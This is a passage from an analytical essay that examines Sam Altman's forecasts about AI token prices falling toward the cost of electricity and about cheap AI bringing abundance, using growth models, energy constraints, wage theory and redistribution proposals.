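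If the company sold 100 times as many tokens on the same research budget, it would need less than three cents per million to recover the cost. This is essentially Altman's plan. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* quotes him as expecting that revenue from inference "eventually subsumes the training expense." But training budgets keep growing, and Altman said OpenAI would have become profitable much earlier if it had not kept increasing its own.

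MBI Deep Dives objects that every AI lab has the same plan. Google can afford to keep inference prices low, which would make it hard for its rivals to recover their training costs. Greater volume also doesn't guarantee greater revenue. Customers of Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, sequenced much more as the cost fell, but the company's revenue was on course to be about the same in 2026 as in 2021.

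So far the shortage has helped the laboratories. Patel says Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI might follow in the third. But if competition pushed token prices down to the cost of inference, laboratories would have to cut back on training or find someone else to pay for it. They could keep training new models at those prices only as long as investors, governments or a parent company were willing to fund the losses.

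### Cheaper models a few months later

The strongest pressure on token prices comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best are only a few months behind the leading closed models. Many companies can host the same open model without having to recover its training cost, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. A laboratory can therefore charge extra for a given level of ability only until open models catch up. CoreWeave hosts several Chinese open-weight models, and the yearly revenue booked by its inference service grew from $1 million to over $100 million within months. 龙 reports that Altman told an interviewer in July 2026 that he has always assumed good, cheap rival models would exist.

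Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen quickly. In early 2025, Altman put the fall at tenfold a year. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, introduced its V4 model with a temporary 75% discount, and permanently cut the price of text its servers have already processed and stored by 90%. Altman bets that OpenAI could produce its Navier–Stokes proof again, within a year of the first time, for a hundredth of the cost.

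These falls happened even though computing became more expensive to rent. If CoreWeave's two price increases are typical, rental prices rose by more than a third in 2026. A tenfold fall in the cost of an answer would then require each answer to use about one-fourteenth as much computing. Better models and software can achieve that, but they leave electricity's share of the cost about the same.

### Why bills can still rise

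In June 2026 Altman called the cost of tokens "a huge issue" for customers (Morales, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*). A customer's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. That number has risen sharply because models now reason at length and an agent may call a model many times to plan, search, use software and check its work.

Suppose a company pays $4 for 1,000 chatbot answers of 400 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens. Later the price falls to $1 per million, and the company pays $200 for an agent to do 1,000 jobs that take 200,000 tokens each. Its bill is 50 times higher even though the price per token fell by 90%, but it presumably gets much more useful work.

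Customers may also have to spend more because their competitors do. Altman recalled in October 2026 that a few years earlier it was hard to usefully spend more than a dollar of computing on a question. Now a user can set thousands of teams of agents to work. He said the outcome is obvious if one company can spend $10,000 of computing on a problem and its rival can spend $100,000. In markets like that, companies may respond to cheaper AI by buying more of it rather than spending less.

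### Signs of prices moving toward electricity

The rent on old chips is probably the best early indicator of whether prices will follow costs. Owners have already paid for these chips and will keep running them as long as the rent covers power and upkeep. If newer chips were plentiful, old ones should rent for little more than the cost of their electricity, but in 2026 their rents rose. For prices to follow costs, the price of short contracts should also fall from about $40 million per megawatt toward the $10 million that Microsoft pays. Nvidia's margin would have to fall well below 70%, and the laboratories' revenue per megawatt would have to come much closer to the $10–15 million they pay for computing.

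Token prices would also start to follow power prices. When electricity is 8% of the cost, halving the price of power lowers the total by 4%. If electricity were 90% of the cost, the same cut would lower the total by 45%, and sellers would have good reason to offer discounts when power is cheap.

A glut of data centers could also push prices close to the cost of electricity, but only temporarily. If companies build too many, owners will rent them out for little more than they spend on electricity, because some income is better than none. They will lose money at those prices and stop building, and prices will recover as the chips wear out or demand catches up. Altman's prediction would require prices to stay near the cost of electricity while investors were still willing to pay for new data centers.

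## Whether cheap AI would bring abundance and faster growth

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He calls them "the fundamental limiters on human progress" and concludes that with plenty of both, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else."

Cheap AI and cheap energy would bring abundance only if a shortage of them is what limits most other goods, and if no other shortage takes its place. Altman defines intelligence and energy very broadly, as "ideas, and the ability to make ideas happen." But making ideas happen also takes land, machines, building permits and clinical trials. If he means to include all of these, he is right almost by definition, but cheap AI and cheap energy would supply only part of what is needed.

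### When half of a process becomes free

A drug company that spends $5 million designing each drug and $5 million testing it can finish 10 drugs a year on a budget of $100 million. If AI makes design free, the company can spend the whole budget on testing and finish 20. Better AI can't raise output further, because each drug still needs $5 million of testing. If the company can't find more clinics and patients for its tests, output doesn't rise at all.

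Altman's best reply is that better drug design can replace some of the testing. If one tested drug in ten used to work and AI raises that to five in ten, the same number of tests yields five times as many working drugs. The gain therefore depends on how far intelligence can replace the things that stay scarce, such as testing.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily producers can replace one input with more of another. It is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions, and it rises as substitution becomes easier. When σ is below one, the scarcest input limits output however plentiful the others become, a limit that disappears when σ is one or above.

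### Weak links in the whole economy

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in the late 2010s. They concluded that AI could in principle make growth explode, but that sectors that are hard to improve hold it back, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). As a task becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so the tasks that haven't improved make up most of the economy and limit how fast it grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Computing costs almost nothing now, yet business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at about 4% of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

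Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. This is probably the best historical evidence against Altman's inference, because cheap computation is the closest precedent for cheap intelligence. The evidence is imperfect because AI can increasingly make such decisions itself.

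Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if AI performs some tasks without limit and at no cost:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of all costs that went to those tasks. The formula assumes that everyone else keeps doing their old work, so it gives a more pessimistic estimate than the drug example, in which the company moved its money into testing. The table applies the formula to several cases.

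| Share of costs that AI makes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (half of all paid work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. At that value, AI that did half of all paid work for free would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.75, it would more than triple output, so the gain depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI.

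They also simulate the future. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up at first in every simulation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model no longer applies at that point.

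The historical data behind these simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks firms automated each year by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic." They find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950. If firms automated only half as many tasks as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

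### If machines can do everything

Altman's robots belong to a different kind of model, in which machines do all the work, including the work of making more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with the simplest version:

output = A × machines + B × workers

A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is one and owners use every machine to build more, the number of machines doubles every year without any new inventions. If research raises A to two, the number triples every year.

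Natural resources would slow this process but would not necessarily stop it. They currently account for less than 5% of income. If they accounted for 5% and machines did everything else, each percentage point of technological progress would add 20 points to long-run growth under Trammell and Korinek's formula. When machines account for only a third of production, the same progress adds about 1.5 points.

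Automating research could speed growth up further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research but automates only 5% of other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop and the limits on computing power and training data that may slow it.

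In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo takes a middle position. He assumes that AI can do every job, including scientific work, but does not find that this alone produces explosive growth. In his model, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of computing power, so output can explode only if the supply of computing does. The supply of chips and electricity would then limit how fast the whole economy could grow.

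People who expect weak links to limit growth mostly agree on the mathematics with those who expect explosive growth. They disagree about whether machines can replace people in every essential task. If machines can, then as a whole they substitute for labor, and standard models consistently predict explosive growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu found in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). If even 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

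Growth statistics may not settle the question for a long time. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything is indistinguishable for the next 75 years from one that never will. Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and machines are mostly below one, but they don't settle the question either, because they describe machines that could not do everything.

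### What scientists report so far

Altman expects some of the largest gains to come from faster science. He wrote in 2025 that scientists already reported being "two or three times more productive" with AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a smaller effect. In its survey of 637 American and British scientists, AI saved respondents nearly seven hours a week on average, enough time to do about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week.

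Nearly half of the scientists questioned for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They resemble a drug company that can design drugs for free but whose clinics are too full to test them. These answers are the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog also means they have more ideas to test, which gives laboratories a reason to expand. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks still constraining discovery are ones AI "may not yet be very good at." Better laboratory robots could reduce the backlog.

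OpenAI's own researchers are similarly careful. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had joined a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they were probably keener on AI than most. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that the gains depend on how many research tasks AI performs, how well it performs them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are, so they should differ by field. Mathematics should speed up sooner than cancer research, for example, because it needs no laboratory.

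Discoveries also have to reach people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative but argue that the speed of the transformation will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's abilities. Their argument counts more against Altman's date for abundance, the "2030s," than against his claim that it is "theoretically" possible. Competition may shorten the delay, since a new company built around AI doesn't have to wait for an old one to reorganize. Courts and planning offices don't face that competition, and Altman covers them only with a parenthetical mention of "good governance."

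### Electricity as a limit

More efficient chips may not reduce AI's demand for power. If the electricity needed for a computation falls by 29% a year, total use will still rise if people run over 40% more computation each year, because the rebound effect then outweighs the savings. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) compares AI to James Watt's steam engine, which burned coal more efficiently and so spread to new industries, and England's coal consumption rose sharply. The paper cites projections that AI's electricity use in the United States will rise from 53–76 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 165–326 in 2028.

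James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the research firm BloombergNEF forecast in July 2026 that American data centers will need 194 gigawatts by 2035, or 20% of the country's power. Seven months earlier, the firm had forecast 106 gigawatts. A forecast that rises 83% in seven months isn't a reliable guide to 2035, but demand is clearly growing. If OpenAI reached Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week, it alone would add 194 gigawatts in less than four years.

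The planet has enough energy for this. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. The harder problems are building plants and power lines quickly and getting local people to accept them. Slow permits and power connections were already delaying American data centers in 2025. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents' complaints included higher utility bills.

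Altman's remedy is to build far more generation, which could lower prices for everyone. The effect on bills depends partly on who pays for the grid. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year on lines and equipment and sells 100 billion kilowatt-hours, so its grid charge is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then buy another 25 billion kilowatt-hours. If they need new lines costing $1 billion a year, the charge falls to 8.8 cents for everyone. If the new lines cost $4 billion a year, it rises to 11.2 cents, unless the data centers pay the difference.

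Developers can sometimes build a data center within months, while a large power plant usually takes years. Until new plants open, data centers compete with households and factories for existing power. Voters could therefore be right that their bills will rise in the near term, even if Altman is right about prices in the long run.

### Wages when a computer can do the job

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than a computer would cost to do the same work. Restrepo concludes that once AI can do everything, wages for replaceable work settle at the value of the computing power needed to do it. As computing power grows, labor's share of national income falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

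Altman's coding example implied that AI could do an hour of human work for about six cents. If electricity is 8% of that cost and everything else became free, the cost would fall to about half a cent, the price of enough electricity to boil two cups of water. A programmer with no other skill could then charge no more than half a cent for an hour's work.

Most people can do more than one thing, however, and in Restrepo's model they move to the work that would require the most computing power to automate. Computing is also still scarce. By the rough estimates he cites, all the world's computers have the raw processing power of only 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. AI needs far less computing than a brain for some tasks, but the comparison suggests that wages have some protection until computing becomes very plentiful, as Altman forecasts it will.

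Even then, low wages in dollars need not mean poverty, because goods would be cheaper too. Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much in real terms as before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He reasons that some workers could always set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. Since a competitive market already puts people where they produce most, their total wages with AI must be at least as high, though individual workers can still lose a lot.

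The proof fails if both economies need the same limited resource, because the one without AI would have to outbid data centers for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Under Altman's forecast, electricity would be the most important such resource. Workers could be priced out of it if AI's cost converges to the cost of power because power is scarce and expensive, but even a small wage might buy plenty if power is abundant.

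Some work may escape this competition. Altman argues that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. Trammell and Korinek suggest that customers may keep wanting a human for childcare, sports, the arts and religious services, though they add that economic theory can't predict what such services will pay. Restrepo is more skeptical. He thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, which would limit these wages too unless customers refused the machine however good it was.

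### Sharing the gains

*The Gentle Singularity* warns of "whole classes of jobs going away" but contains no specific plan for compensating people. Altman expects a much richer world to consider policies it could not have considered before, and to change its social contract gradually. He also wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

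Cheap access would help people more as consumers than as workers. Someone who loses a job to AI could buy the same AI for a few cents, but could hardly make a living by selling its work, because every customer could buy it for a few cents too.

Altman was more specific in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), which proposed taxing large companies and privately held land at 2.5% of their value each year and distributing the proceeds to all adult citizens. Such a tax suits the economy Restrepo describes, in which income moves from workers to the owners of computing power. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

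The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thinks Altman's essay avoids the hardest questions. Altman points to the industrial revolution as evidence that people find new things to do. Mowshowitz replies that earlier machines were tools that extended what people could do, while an AI that is better at everything would take the new jobs as well. He also thinks "society will adapt" is not a plan when the most capable agents in society are AIs.

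Mowshowitz grants that Altman has a good reason to be vague, because any specific proposal would draw attacks before people could see that the choice was necessary. He expects a very rich society to treat its less fortunate members rather well, but worries that nothing would force its elite to do so. Workers can demand a share of the gains while companies still need them, but Altman's plan postpones much of the bargaining until after the wealth arrives.
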